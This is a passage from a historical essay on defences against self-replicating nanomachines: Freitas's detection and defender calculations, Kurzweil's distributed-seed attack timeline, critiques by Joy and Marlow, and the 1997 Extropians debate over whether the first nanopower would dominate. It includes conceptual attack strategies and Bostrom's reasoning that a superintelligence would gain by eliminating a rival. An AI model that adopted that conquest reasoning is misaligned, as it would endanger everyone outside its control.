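Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply elsewhere before attacking living things. On the seabed, they could feed on methane deposits. He calculated that they would measurably warm the water above them by the time they weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, having used less than a billionth of the carbon available there. Replicators made from rock and powered by sunlight would multiply slowly, taking about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life on Earth, and regular soil sampling would almost certainly find them.

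Airborne replicators would give much less warning. They would take carbon dioxide from the air, run on sunlight and spread as a dust that blocked light from everything below. Freitas estimated that the smallest practical version, about half a micron across, could grow from one machine to a layer shading the whole Earth in two days, if the wind spread it quickly enough. Instruments of the time could detect a one percent change in sunlight, but that would come only three and a half hours before the layer was complete. He hoped for dust monitors that could detect a hundred-millionth of the full layer, which would extend the warning to about 14 hours at the same rate of growth.

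Freitas proposed clearing the air with an enormous net carried in pieces by flying nanorobots. Each of a million sites around the world, roughly one per town, would launch 88 kilograms of these robots, and the mesh would have openings of 460 billionths of a metre. The robots would weigh 88,000 tonnes in all, would not copy themselves, and together could sweep the Earth's whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is longer than even the improved warning time, so the dust might block the sun for a while before the defence removed it. Freitas argued that the defenders could still catch up, because solar-powered replicators stop growing exponentially once they shade one another.

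### Attackers who build first and destroy later

Freitas thought attackers who only wanted to destroy would be harder to stop than replicators that convert biomass into copies of themselves. Such attackers could let their machines multiply quietly, then order all of them to stop copying themselves and start attacking. He called this strategy "Build/Destroy".

During the building phase, the defence has other advantages besides the advance preparation that Drexler stressed. Its machines can concentrate on fighting, while the attacker's also have to copy themselves and hide. Disabling a complicated machine also takes less energy and material than making one. Once the destruction starts, only advance preparation remains a full advantage.

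Freitas gave a simple condition for a force of defenders that cannot replicate to hold replicators in check:

M_defenders ≥ (t_destroy / τ) × M_replicators

If a defender needs ten seconds to find and disable a replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. The required mass rises with search time, so defenders that took an hour to find each target would need 36 times the replicators' mass.

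Finding replicators during the building phase would require very thorough surveillance. Freitas imagined monitors small enough to enter living cells, each spending 100 seconds on an inspection. Visiting every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year would take 10^21 monitors. They would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres in total and use 10 gigawatts, around 0.1 percent of the power humanity was then generating. Freitas calculated that they would detect a milligram of hostile machines in a 30-metre redwood in about a tenth of a second. He also described a separate system of about 10^11 monitors in each human body, which would check every cell once a day.

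These figures show that the hardware for a global watch need not be very large, but they are based on the assumption that a monitor could recognise a well-disguised weapon in 100 seconds. Freitas included friend-or-foe recognition in the long research programme he recommended.

Freitas wanted two measures to begin earlier. The first was an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial replicators that forage for themselves, exempting computer simulations. The second was continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites, at first by extending existing climate-observation programmes. As nanotechnology advanced, a worldwide system would also sample land, sea and air directly for nanorobots. He wrote that "policing authorities" would receive the warnings but did not say who would appoint them.

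### The cost of a late alarm

In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) described an attack designed to leave a defence as little time as possible. A single replicator starting in one place would need weeks to spread around the globe, and people might detect it before it did. Kurzweil therefore imagined replicators that first spread everywhere while using only one in every 10^15 of the biosphere's carbon atoms. At a chosen moment, they would all start copying themselves where they were. About 50 doublings would multiply them a thousand trillionfold and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes.

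By Freitas's carbon inventory, a seed of that size would contain only about 1.1 kilograms of carbon, spread over the entire planet. Its 50 doublings take 90 minutes, or about 108 seconds each, so a delay of *d* seconds makes the outbreak 2^(d/108) times larger. An 18-minute delay allows ten more doublings, which makes the outbreak about 1,000 times larger.

| Time after the trigger | Doublings | Carbon in replicators | Share of the biosphere's carbon |
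|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 1 kilogram | one part in 10^15 |
| 18 minutes | 10 | 1 tonne | one part in 10^12 |
| 36 minutes | 20 | 1,000 tonnes | one part in a billion |
| 54 minutes | 30 | 1 million tonnes | one part in a million |
| 72 minutes | 40 | 1 billion tonnes | one part in a thousand |
| 90 minutes | 50 | 1 trillion tonnes | all of it |

If a defence detected the attack only when one percent of the biosphere was gone, it would have 12 minutes before the rest was gone too. Defenders flown in by jet airliner from a base 270 kilometres away would take about 18 minutes to arrive, and the outbreak would grow a thousandfold in that time. A defence against this attack therefore needs sensors and defenders everywhere in advance, including in countries whose governments have not requested them.

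Kurzweil's timetable leaves out Freitas's heat limit. Even with the corrected energy figure, a last doubling in 108 seconds would heat the Earth's surface to more than 2,000 kelvin and burn the replicators' food long before they could consume it. Only machines that wasted almost no energy as heat could come close to Kurzweil's 90 minutes. At the ordinary rate of heat release, the attack would run at full speed for about the first hour and then have to slow down.

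This helps the defence little in the first hour, which matters most. The seeds are spread so evenly that they create no hot spots. After 54 minutes, with a million tonnes of replicators at work, their heat would average only about two watts per square metre, compared with more than 300 from sunlight in Freitas's model. Infrared satellites are good at spotting a local outbreak, but they would probably notice this one too late.

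Freitas's monitors inside cells would do much better. If the seeds were machines of his minimum size, there would be about one for every 500 million cells. Monitors inspecting 10^19 cells a second would find billions of seeds every second, so they could raise the alarm during the weeks before the trigger if they recognised them. But the network would be far too small to end the attack, because it would inspect each cell only about once a year. Removing every seed within a day would take about 365 times as many monitors.

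Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about how to supply the extra machines. Freitas told Kurzweil that surveillance should be enough if the defence also had factories in place to produce large numbers of defenders that cannot copy themselves. Kurzweil agreed for the early years, but he expected that once advanced AI had produced a great variety of nanomachines, defenders would have to replicate on the spot, as immune cells do.

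The table above suggests that a reserve as heavy as Freitas's 88,000-tonne net would outweigh the replicators' carbon for about the first 47 minutes. Defenders that cannot copy themselves could therefore manage if the alarm came early and the reserve was well spread out. If the alarm came after an hour, they would face tens of millions of tonnes of replicators, which only enormous stockpiles or replicating defenders could match.

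### NanoShield and a possible natural limit

In 2006 Michael Vassar and Freitas drafted the NanoShield plan for the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with risks to human survival. They were responding partly to Drexler's warning and to Freitas's own calculations. They opened the plan by naming biological weapons and new diseases as probably the more immediate danger. The foundation also proposed bunkers, large enough for children to grow up in, as a fallback if its shields against biological and nanotechnology threats failed.

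The Lifeboat Foundation could not afford to build such a shield. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), its spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said it would not be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. Utility fog is Hall's idea of a cloud of tiny robots that link arms to form solid objects, so a curtain of it could act as a movable barrier. The fund's first goal was a $30,000 study by Freitas of whether nature might already prevent the worst attacks.

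In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas explained that the reactions for building diamond structures seemed very reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, several crucial steps might leave atoms in the wrong place. A free-living replicator would be too small to contain spare production lines or to check for errors at every step, so if mistakes were common enough, it could never finish copying itself. A desktop factory could avoid these errors by refrigerating the small region where the reactions take place.

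If Freitas is right, defence would be much easier and nanotechnology would still be useful. The heat of a fast attack would also make it harder for replicators to work. Freitas's 2000 paper includes Drexler's estimate that one kind of molecular force sensor would give a false reading 0.2 percent of the time at 300 kelvin and 3 percent of the time at 500 kelvin. But this possible limit applies to machines that build diamond. Bacteria copy themselves at room temperature using other chemistry, and a weapon-maker could try to imitate them. The Ottawa experiments of 2026 took place at 4 kelvin, so they do not show whether the reactions would work in warm surroundings.

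### A shield that attacks what it protects

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought the defence might be as dangerous as the threat. Joy (2000) reread *Engines of Creation* for an essay in *Wired* and found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. His career in software had taught him that people overestimate their ability to design reliable systems, and he feared that a shield could develop a kind of autoimmune disease. In a reply to Freitas later that year, he called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quoted the remark and answered that without defensive research, an attack would succeed.

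Kurzweil replied that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, because people with no immune system soon die. But an autoimmune disease harms one patient, while a fault in a planetary shield could harm every living thing at once. His comparison shows that a risky defence can be better than none, but not how reliable this one would have to be before anyone should switch it on.

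He also pointed to antivirus software, which programmers had built up piece by piece as new viruses appeared. By 2006 it had kept the damage well below the benefits of computers and networks. This is evidence that defenders can keep up with attackers who can invent new methods. But antivirus companies learn from outbreaks that infect only some computers, and their customers can restore lost files from a backup, which the biosphere does not have.

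Defensive software can also fail in the way Joy feared. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A planetary shield would need updates too, and sending one to every part at once would carry a similar risk. Its operators could test each update in a small region first, although new weapons might spread before the tests were finished.

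Joy's objection is weaker against Freitas's design than against Kurzweil's because Freitas's defenders cannot copy themselves. If they malfunction, the damage is limited by the number already built, which falls as machines break down. A faulty defender that replicates, as Kurzweil's can, is itself gray goo. Freitas's restriction is therefore valuable even if it forces a defence to keep larger reserves.

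Joy's main alternative was to give up the most dangerous research. By late 2003 he sounded less hopeful about stopping it, and told *Wired* that people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start". Freitas quoted this as an admission, because it is close to Drexler's strategy.

### Marlow's superswarm

The novelist John Robert Marlow accepted that the world needed a defence but disliked Drexler's. In *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller *Nano*, Marlow (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He understood them as weapons of mass destruction controlled by an infallible non-human intelligence. That description is unfair to Drexler's proposal, which used AI mainly to design the shield. Marlow's criticism is a better argument against letting one central system decide whether to fight.

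He first ruled out slower weapons. A nuclear strike would have to come before anyone could confirm the alarm, and if the blast scattered even one surviving replicator, the outbreak would start again elsewhere. Instead, he proposed a "superswarm" of small machines already present on the surface, in the oceans and deep underground. They would take hostile replicators apart and use the atoms to make more of themselves.

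Hostile machines might destroy the nearest defenders before they could call for help, so Marlow proposed that every member of the swarm continually transmit a signal that all was well. Its neighbours would attack if the signal stopped or weakened, so jamming it would trigger a counterattack. Scouts would also travel in search of impostors, and would have to report in person at changing places and times.

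The swarm would have no command centre, because Marlow thought one would slow the response and give an enemy something to capture. Healthy parts could attack any part that malfunctioned or fell under hostile control. This would protect reasonably well against local faults, but not against a design error that all the parts share. Marlow's alarm also has a weakness, because an attacker could make the swarm multiply at any time by jamming the signal. Marlow expected a false alarm to do little harm, since the swarm would destroy only hostile machines and grow from lifeless material, but this assumes that it would identify both without error while multiplying.

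Marlow admitted that if the whole swarm went wrong, it would attack everywhere at once and nothing could stop it. He offered his plan for discussion without recommending it, and he thought the surest route to survival was to settle other worlds quickly. His design is more like Drexler's white blood cells than he seems to have realised. Because it replicates, it is also more exposed to Joy's objection than Freitas's defence is.

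### Factories without free-living replicators

The argument that factories need no free-living replicators appears to remove much of the need for a shield. Phoenix and Drexler restated it in their 2004 paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which Freitas quotes at length. They added that such replicators would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try.

According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gray goo would need five features in one small package: a means of moving, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a system for digesting random chemicals, and tools for building copies. A factory machine needs only the building tools, and the center saw no military or commercial use for a machine with all five features. It saw some use for blackmail, and it worried about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses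 for fun.

Joy had given a reason why such weapons might have a military use. He thought attackers could make them selective, so that they affected only one region or a genetically distinct group of people. A state that would never release gray goo might consider a selective weapon. Freitas gave Phoenix and Drexler a simpler answer, arguing that if physics allows a machine, somebody might build it even if it is undesirable and unnecessary.

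All three nevertheless wanted to prohibit dangerous replicators. The Foresight Institute had already drafted voluntary guidelines, which reached version 3.7 in June 2000. Kurzweil summarised the guidelines' central rule as an agreement by nanotechnologists not to develop physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment. For other replicators, a passage on safety standards that Marlow reprinted with his essay gives the example of a rule limiting an assembler to 20 generations of copies. Twenty doublings turn one machine into about a million, which together would weigh about two billionths of a gram at Freitas's minimum size.

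Rules like these can make accidents very unlikely, but an attacker can remove the limit on copying. Kurzweil made the same point about Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators have to receive their instructions from a secure central source, because someone could redesign them to keep the instructions and pass them on. The guidelines also create a problem for the defence, since a shield that copies itself outdoors would break their central rule. Freitas's defenders would need no exception, but Kurzweil wanted one for a planetary immune system and another for self-replicating probes to other stars. Somebody would then have to decide who may use these exceptions, and inspectors would have trouble telling a government's replicating shield from a replicating weapon.

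Phoenix and Drexler worried more about factory-made weapons than about gray goo, so they thought the danger should be discussed as part of arms control. Every design described here has a serious gap in its defence against such weapons. An immune system tuned to detect unauthorised copying would not react to a million drones from a factory, because the drones do not copy themselves. It could be built to recognise and destroy them, but whoever controlled it could then disarm any army on Earth.

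## Would the first power to master nanotechnology rule the rest?

In August and September 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether the first power with nanotechnology would dominate the world, and whether the world could survive if no power did. Their messages are the closest documentary link between active shields and the singleton. Bostrom started the discussion, used Drexler's term "active shields", and reported what Drexler had told him about the subject.

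### World government or many shields

Bostrom (1997), then at the London School of Economics, began on 18 August by asking, in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, how best to deal with the spread of nuclear bombs and other weapons of mass destruction. He thought an early form of nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life before people had settled in space. He rejected the view, which some people had defended, that everyone has a right to their own nuclear bomb. He argued that one bomb could kill more than a million people and that more than one person in a million would probably use theirs, so everybody would die. He suggested world government as a possible answer and asked whether anyone had a better one.

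Dan Clemmensen (1997) replied the same evening that governments can control nuclear weapons because making them takes a large plant that is hard to hide. To stop nanotechnology weapons, they would have to watch the entire population, and he was not sure that even this would help. Anders Sandberg (1997), a Swedish researcher who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, agreed the next day. A government that tried to keep the technology to itself would face disgruntled experts, industrial spies and "nerds in basements". Trying to control them would produce a growing police state and might still fail. Threats of retaliation would deter most people, but in a large population somebody would be too deranged to care.

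Sandberg therefore wanted a defence that would work after someone had released a weapon. He would invest in active shields, "several of them", each slightly different from everyone else's. He did not explain why they should differ, but the idea resembles Drexler's advice to use different designs for the same task. A weapon that got through one shield might not get through the next. The shields would also have different owners, which suited the many libertarians on the list.

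On 20 August Bostrom asked whether anybody knew of work on the feasibility of active shields against an enemy with nanotechnology. He added that Drexler had told him he thought nanotechnology and intelligent life could coexist stably. Bostrom was inclined to agree, but he feared that the world might have to "tunnel" through an impossible stage to get there. Sandberg could offer only a comparison with biology. Immune systems cope fairly well with natural "goo", though they use a noticeable amount of energy, so he thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

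In another message that day, Bostrom still favoured world government, this time as a reformed United Nations in which each country's influence would roughly match its real power. He expected it to waste a few billion dollars a year and considered that a fair price for a lower risk of annihilation. He also wrote that Drexler deliberately played down the darker scenarios in his speeches and publications. If so, Bostrom took Drexler's ideas from conversation as well as from *Engines of Creation*.

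### The first nanopower

The discussion soon moved to a thread called *Goo prophylaxis*, where Yudkowsky argued that viruses still make people ill, even though the immune system is far more sophisticated than any virus, because destroying is easier than creating. He added that if a first strike with nanotechnology had a high enough chance of success, mutual deterrence would fail and the technology should belong to "a *single* group". Bostrom quoted this on 26 August and agreed, adding that the group could be democratic. Bostrom had raised world government a week earlier, but in this thread Yudkowsky proposed limiting nanotechnology itself to one group.

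Hal Finney (1997), a programmer known for his work on cryptography, drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with viruses. Viruses exist to reproduce, and most of the damage they do is a side effect. Gray goo would also have to copy itself before it could do much harm, and defenders could attack whatever machinery it used for copying. Finney expected something like a fight between predators, with stable regions of cooperating replicators separated by "war zones" whose borders would shift. He thought the defenders might have an advantage because they could cooperate, while people who wanted to destroy everything would also be fighting each other.

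Bostrom answered that someone could design machines solely for destruction. He also noted that Finney's prediction assumed the first nanopower would not obtain world dominion, an assumption he found "very dubious". Finney described a world in which many groups already had mature nanotechnology. Bostrom asked how such a world could come about, since one group would have the technology first. He called this the "genesis problem".

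Mark Grant (1997) mocked the worry by rewriting Bostrom's sentence for the years 1937 and 1337, replacing nanotechnology with nuclear weapons and gunpowder. He argued that people had repeatedly feared a new weapon would make its first owner master of the world, but this had not happened because a balance of power soon appears when several groups can develop the weapon. While "the bad guys" worked on gray goo, everyone else would be preparing defences. The one difference Grant saw this time was that one group might already be powerful enough to prevent competing research.

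Bostrom considered that difference one of the main reasons to expect a single winner. The other was that a stronger nanopower could eliminate a weaker one and then easily repair any damage to itself. This second reason separates nanotechnology from Grant's examples, because replicating factories would let the winner rebuild quickly instead of spending decades among ruins, as it would after a nuclear war. But factories cannot replace dead citizens, so a government that cared about its people would still fear a rival able to kill them. Grant had accused Bostrom of siding with the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every other species. Bostrom replied that he had taken no side and was only discussing what was likely to happen.

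Yudkowsky replied to Grant on 28 August that gunpowder could not subdue an enemy within days. He thought nuclear weapons could have done so, though nobody had used them that way, and that nanotechnology could too. Since nanotechnology reproduces, everyone could have it. He thought a world with three or four nanopowers might be about as stable as the nuclear world, depending on how well a first strike would work. With more than a hundred, he wrote, it would be as if everybody owned a nuclear arsenal, and "We'd be doomed".

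Yudkowsky's reply shows why Grant's balance of power might be fatal if it had too many members, but it doesn't show that the first power would win before the others caught up. The nuclear precedent doesn't settle that either, because the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs in 1946 and could hardly have conquered the Soviet Union with them. Replicating factories would remove that shortage, so a future leading power might have both the weapons and the time that the United States lacked. Grant's history includes no example of how a power in that position behaves.

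### How long would a lead last?

In *Goo prophylaxis*, Carl Feynman (1997) made the best argument against Bostrom's forecast. He accepted that a human army fighting diamond-like machines would be like "a bear trying to fight a helicopter gunship", but he doubted that anybody would get to such machines in one step. An assembler made of stiff material can work more precisely and so build stiffer material, but engineers have to build that assembler with a softer one.

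Feynman nicknamed the stages after materials. Life was already "nylonoid" nanotechnology, because protein is about as strong and stiff as nylon. It would build "kevlaroid" machines, which would build "quartzoid" ones, then "sapphireoid" and finally diamond-like ones. Each stage would be valuable in itself and take thousands of "genius-years", so nobody would get through all of them alone and in secret. By the time anyone had diamond-like weapons, the world would have spent years learning to fight with the earlier kinds.

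A long exchange followed about how hard the design work would be. Feynman pointed out that the simplest self-reproducing organism contains about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. The first program of that size he knew of, IBM's OS/360, had taken 5,000 man-years. Bostrom replied that a crude replicator would need much less work than an optimised product. In Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical world of cells on a grid, people had built a universal computer by joining identical parts into larger identical parts. Feynman objected that the grid is a perfect world with no dirt in it. Bostrom had also believed that Drexler's published bearings and gears were optimised, but Feynman said they were nearly the first designs that had not exploded in simulation. Bostrom conceded this on 1 September.

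Feynman also doubted that a leader could keep its secret. He argued that it would need enormous resources for the next stage, and that everybody would notice if it sold products or threatened people to get them. Once rivals knew what was possible, they would work frantically to catch up. Damien Sullivan (1997) added that the trailing laboratories could together apply more brainpower than the leader. Bostrom answered that the leader could form partnerships too, and that other laboratories would rather join it than its competitors. He also thought it could sell medicines that are very expensive to make by other means, without revealing how it had made them.

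His most important reply was that slow progress in technology does not guarantee slow progress in military power. Even on a long road, one small advance might bring an enormous military benefit, and the power that made it first would have "an easy match" against the one just behind. On 31 August Bostrom tried to state precisely what Feynman would have to show. Let L be the most advanced stage the leader has reached and C the stage its competitors have reached. Then for every generation *i* of weapon:

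if L ≥ weapon(i) and L ≥ defence(ABC), then either C ≥ immune(i), or C ≥ weapon(j) and L < immune(j) for some j

Here "defence(ABC)" is the stage at which nanotechnology protects its owner against atomic, biological, chemical and conventional attack. The formula means that whenever the leader could attack without fear of ordinary weapons, its rivals must already have either an immune system against that attack or a weapon the leader cannot stop.

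This has to be true at every stage, so Bostrom needs only one exception, and he gives two reasons to expect one. Design-ahead might let a leader build many new machines as soon as it had the tools. Faster design would also turn the same delay into a larger gap. A rival one year behind is one generation behind if each generation takes a year, but twelve behind if each takes a month.

Bostrom added that even a perfect balance would not be enough to ensure stability. He took an example from Drexler, in which two men pointing guns at each other's heads are evenly matched but their situation is unstable. Feynman would therefore need a separate argument about first strikes.

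Before attacking, the leader must also know that it is ahead. On 27 August Bostrom had written that a divided world might last if neither side could be confident that it was the stronger. Secrecy protects the leader's advantage, but if every laboratory works in secret, the leader cannot easily tell how close its rivals are, which makes attacking riskier.

Feynman wrote that he "entirely" agreed with Bostrom about one case. If a superintelligence able to do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time arrived before nanotechnology or early in its development, only the lack of molecular tools would slow development, and the remaining stages would follow almost at once. Feynman's argument from a ladder of stages therefore assumes that human engineers do the work. Progress since 1997 has been slow and mostly public, as he expected, but nobody has yet reached the stages at which a sudden military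 advantage might appear.

### Would conquest be worth it?

Feynman had another objection, which applies even if the leader could win. He thought the world is stable because subduing a weaker country usually costs more than it brings in. Nanotechnology would make conquest cheaper, but it would also reduce what the conqueror gained, because everything would be cheap and anyone who wanted raw materials could get them from the asteroid belt.

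Bostrom told him to forget about the Earth, because "half the universe" was at stake. Three days later, Bostrom listed the costs and benefits to a superintelligence of attacking a rival that was still at an early stage and had refused to merge with it. An attack would tie up some resources for a while, might cause damage, and would end any trade with the rival. The attacker would gain the rival's half of everything ever colonised and would be safe from later attack. Bostrom concluded that the benefits were far greater, with two exceptions: a balance of terror in which both sides would be annihilated, and strong ethical motives.

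Feynman had appealed to the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. The principle is a good reason to trade with a weaker neighbour instead of ignoring it, but it does not show that trading is better than taking the neighbour's resources. Bostrom's attacker would use those resources to make the goods it had previously bought, and would own everything it made.

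Bostrom's calculation takes victory for granted. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p and that an attacker who fails loses everything. Let u(x) be the value the attacker places on a share x of all resources, with u(0) = 0. Leaving aside the danger of a later attack by the rival, striking is worthwhile only if

p × u(1) > u(½)

An attack is worthwhile at any chance of success above 50 percent if the second half of the universe is worth as much to the attacker as the first, but the chance must exceed 99 percent if the first half already provides 99 percent of what the attacker wants. Bostrom had in mind an agent for which twice the resources are always twice as good. Human voters would probably get very little from a second hundred billion galaxies. They might still support an attack out of fear, because sharing is worth less if the rival may strike later. Safety, the second benefit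 Bostrom describes, therefore matters more to human governments than the first.

Finney doubted that this sort of reasoning would persuade many people. He wrote on 2 September that most people who had the power to destroy the world would refrain, and that few would kill innocent people all over the planet because they might become competitors. He expected the first laboratories with nanotechnology to start work on countermeasures almost immediately and to deploy them before serious attacks began. Drexler had described this scenario more than ten years earlier, and Finney still found it more plausible than the extreme scenarios discussed on the list. But he agreed with Bostrom that the world would be destroyed if everyone had the power to destroy it.

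### The "near consensus" of 3 September

After two weeks of this, Bostrom (1997) tried to collect what the members agreed on. In *Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, he listed four points and asked whether the group had perhaps reached a "near consensus". They had not, and the next day he sent a revised list with a fifth point.

| Point | 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If research continues, nanotechnology will eventually arrive | If research continues, general assemblers will probably arrive |
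| 2 | An immune system works only if it is global | No sizable area of the Earth may be without an immune system |
| 3 | Without a global immune system, if everybody could make nanomachines, all life would soon die out | Without a global immune system, if most people could make them, all human life would soon die out |
| 4 | Ethics aside, a nanopower able to eliminate or prevent competition would gain by doing so | Unchanged |
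| 5 | (none) | Accidental gray goo is a mild danger compared with goo made for attack |

Sullivan and Curt Adams (1997) questioned even the first point. Sullivan saw no reason to assume that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology must be possible, given the control and power it would need. Adams expected replicators better than present organisms but thought it an open question whether they would be dry machines like Drexler's. Bostrom revised his claim from certain to likely, but the rest of his argument still depends on the machines working.

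The third point applies Bostrom's calculation about private nuclear bombs to nanotechnology. Eric Watt Forste (1997) accepted only that widespread nanotechnology might raise the chance of extinction. Sandberg had seen no evidence that nanomachines would outcompete living things unless someone designed them to wipe out the biosphere. By adding the fifth point, Bostrom largely accepts this and bases the argument on people who want to destroy the world. In an earlier message, he had imagined one religious fanatic spraying replicators over a forest at night from a small aeroplane. The argument then depends on whether such a person could get a working weapon and how well defences would work against it.

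### What "global" has to mean

Adams objected to the second point, replying that his own immune system worked "quite nicely" without being global. He argued that any immune system will be defeated at some point, and if it is a single global one, "then it's all over". He wanted several local systems instead. Feynman accepted that no large area should be without protection but could easily imagine multiple, overlapping systems. Another member wrote in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus* (1997) that a world in which everyone made their own nanomachines would itself be the distributed immune system.

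Bostrom had based his claim on Yudkowsky's argument of "destruction by induction". Yudkowsky argued that an attacker can always destroy one cell of a defence, and therefore all of it, unless the defence grows faster than the attacker destroys it or no single cell can fall. Sandberg had suggested a third possibility, in which the defence loses some cells but then stops the attack. Yudkowsky rejected this and concluded that defenders would have to be everywhere, including the air, the water and even the Earth's molten core. Bostrom agreed on 29 August that only an "infallible global immune system" would be enough.

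The argument by induction is not valid as it stands, because an attacker loses something with every cell it destroys and the defender may repair the damage. The outcome depends on how fast each side destroys and rebuilds, and Freitas compared these rates three years later. Bostrom's other argument, also adapted from Yudkowsky, is better. If an island fights a sea and both have a certain minimum of technology, the sea will win. The island could be a city surrounded by goo or a spore of goo surrounded by defenders. In either case, the side that holds most of the world has more matter and energy and can keep attacking.

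Grant did not think this followed, because every animal is an island in a sea of bacteria and has evolved an effective immune system. A person thrown into a sea of dangerous bacteria would die, but one in a protective suit that could feed on the bacteria would survive until the suit broke down. Grant also argued that nobody had proved that designers could make attackers that would beat equally well-designed defenders. Bostrom fell back on the claim that the sea would eventually reach the technology it needed and then defeat any island that had not become a sea itself.

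Sullivan thought the goo would have to eat many organisms with immune systems before it could form a sea of goo. He had pointed out earlier that rock contains little usable energy and that solar collectors would be large and easy to see. Bostrom suggested that goo might live on dead organic matter or inorganic material. Freitas's later calculations support Sullivan's point about rock, but they also show how much food there is in forests and oceans. That gives Bostrom a good reason to protect wild areas as well as cities.

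The revised second point is fairly strong, but it concerns how much of the Earth needs protection and implies nothing about how many owners that protection should have. Bostrom explicitly accepted this. On 4 September he left open whether independent systems might coexist or overlap, and on 5 September he wrote that in a multipolar world "one immune system or another" must protect the whole Earth.

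### From one shield to one power

Bostrom's argument from worldwide protection to one dominant power depended on what the first nanopower would do before the technology spread. On 29 August he had told Sullivan that the fanatic becomes dangerous only when everyone can use nanotechnology, and that before then it matters what "the big, leading institutions" do with it. The first nanopower would have to either let others acquire assemblers and trust the shields, or stop them. If that power believed that a shield must never fail anywhere, it would have a defensive reason to stop them, and a safe lead would give it the means.

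This step fails if rivals keep close enough behind to defend themselves or retaliate, as Feynman and Grant expected. It also fails if the leader has scruples or thinks shields are good enough to let the technology spread. Several powers might then maintain the worldwide defence together. But a country that neglected its shield could allow goo to grow into a threat to its neighbours, who would want to inspect it and intervene if necessary. They would need some common authority for that, though it could have much less power than a world ruler.

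Adams's objection weakens the argument more than Bostrom acknowledged. If every immune system eventually fails, even a single ruler could not provide the infallible one that Bostrom asked for. Safety would then depend on preventing people from making the weapons, which would again require Clemmensen's surveillance of the entire population. A dominant power could impose such surveillance more easily than a group of rivals could, but the shield was supposed to make it unnecessary.

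The fourth point was meant to show that a leader would gain by using its position. Forste called it "flat-out false" because of comparative advantage. Adams accepted it for two powers but not for several. He gave no reason, but a likely one is that an attacker would bear the whole burden of destroying one rival while the others shared the benefit and prepared to defend themselves. Sullivan thought that the first nanopower would follow its moral feelings even if the game theory was correct, and noted that rich countries had not cleared out poor ones to gain space.

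Bostrom replied that at least one critic had objected to a claim he had not made. He had argued only that it would be rational for the first nanopower to eliminate its competition in the absence of ethical motives, although he also thought this rather likely to happen. He counted powers by their goals, so one nanopower could have a rich internal structure and include many nations with similar aims.

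Counting nations with similar aims as one power makes the fourth point easier to accept, but it also weakens what follows from it, because the single dominant power might be an ordinary alliance. Allies often have similar aims only while they have a common enemy. If their aims diverged after victory, they would become several powers again by Bostrom's definition, and all of them would have nanotechnology.

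On 4 September, Finney made the fullest case against a first strike. He argued that if ethical rules contain the lessons of long experience, the rule against such attacks is evidence that they usually turn out badly. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. The Cold War had cost a great deal, but Finney thought the world was very likely better off than after fifty years under an American nuclear empire. He admitted that conquest might not leave hatred and resistance behind if the weapon left no one to resist. But he thought a power that had eradicated everyone else might become paranoid, suppress all internal differences and spread through the universe as "a nearly mindless plague".

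Bostrom replied that the mathematician John von Neumann and even Bertrand Russell, who was otherwise a pacifist, had favoured a pre-emptive strike. Russell's position was closer to an ultimatum, since he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Bostrom's own proposal on 5 September was similar. Everybody willing to cooperate could join the dominating power, which he hoped would include most of the world, "perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China". Those outside would have to cooperate or give up their military power. The coalition would dissolve their armed forces and prevent them from ever acquiring dangerous nanotechnology, but it would not exterminate their populations.

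This is close to Drexler's coalition of democracies. In the same message, Bostrom cited the warning in *Engines of Creation* that a state might replace its people with obedient machines, and he took this as a further reason to keep totalitarian states from mastering nanotechnology first. He was less troubled by the loss of rivals. Finney valued rivals for their diversity, and Bostrom answered that diversity "can be manufactured" afterwards. But a ruler can shut down any diversity it has designed, so manufactured diversity would not protect people from the ruler as independent rivals might.

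Bostrom also described an arrangement that he thought could work without any guardian or world government. In his "Safe Libertarian Future", which he quoted and defended on 27 August, everybody copies their mind into a computer and lives in a virtual world. They can do almost anything there, but its physics prevents mass murder. Only a robot can act in the physical world, and its hardware lets it carry out only instructions that a majority has approved. Bostrom answered "Yes" when another member asked whether people who refused to upload would be forced to.

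He thought this was the only way an almost completely libertarian society could exist long after strong nanotechnology arrived. The arrangement has no ruler in the usual sense, but it has one decision procedure for the whole physical world, and everyone would have to change how they live. It resembles what he later called a singleton, although it is meant to leave individuals as free as possible.

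On 31 August a member named Forrest Bishop asked for a summary of the thread and mentioned that he had forwarded one message to Freitas, who was interested but very busy. Bostrom replied that he was planning a paper about "nanotechnology and strategy" and would use material from the discussions. His reply is evidence that the debate influenced his later plans. The forwarded message shows that Freitas knew of the debate, but not that it affected his calculations of 2000.

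### Why Gubrud expected a balance to collapse

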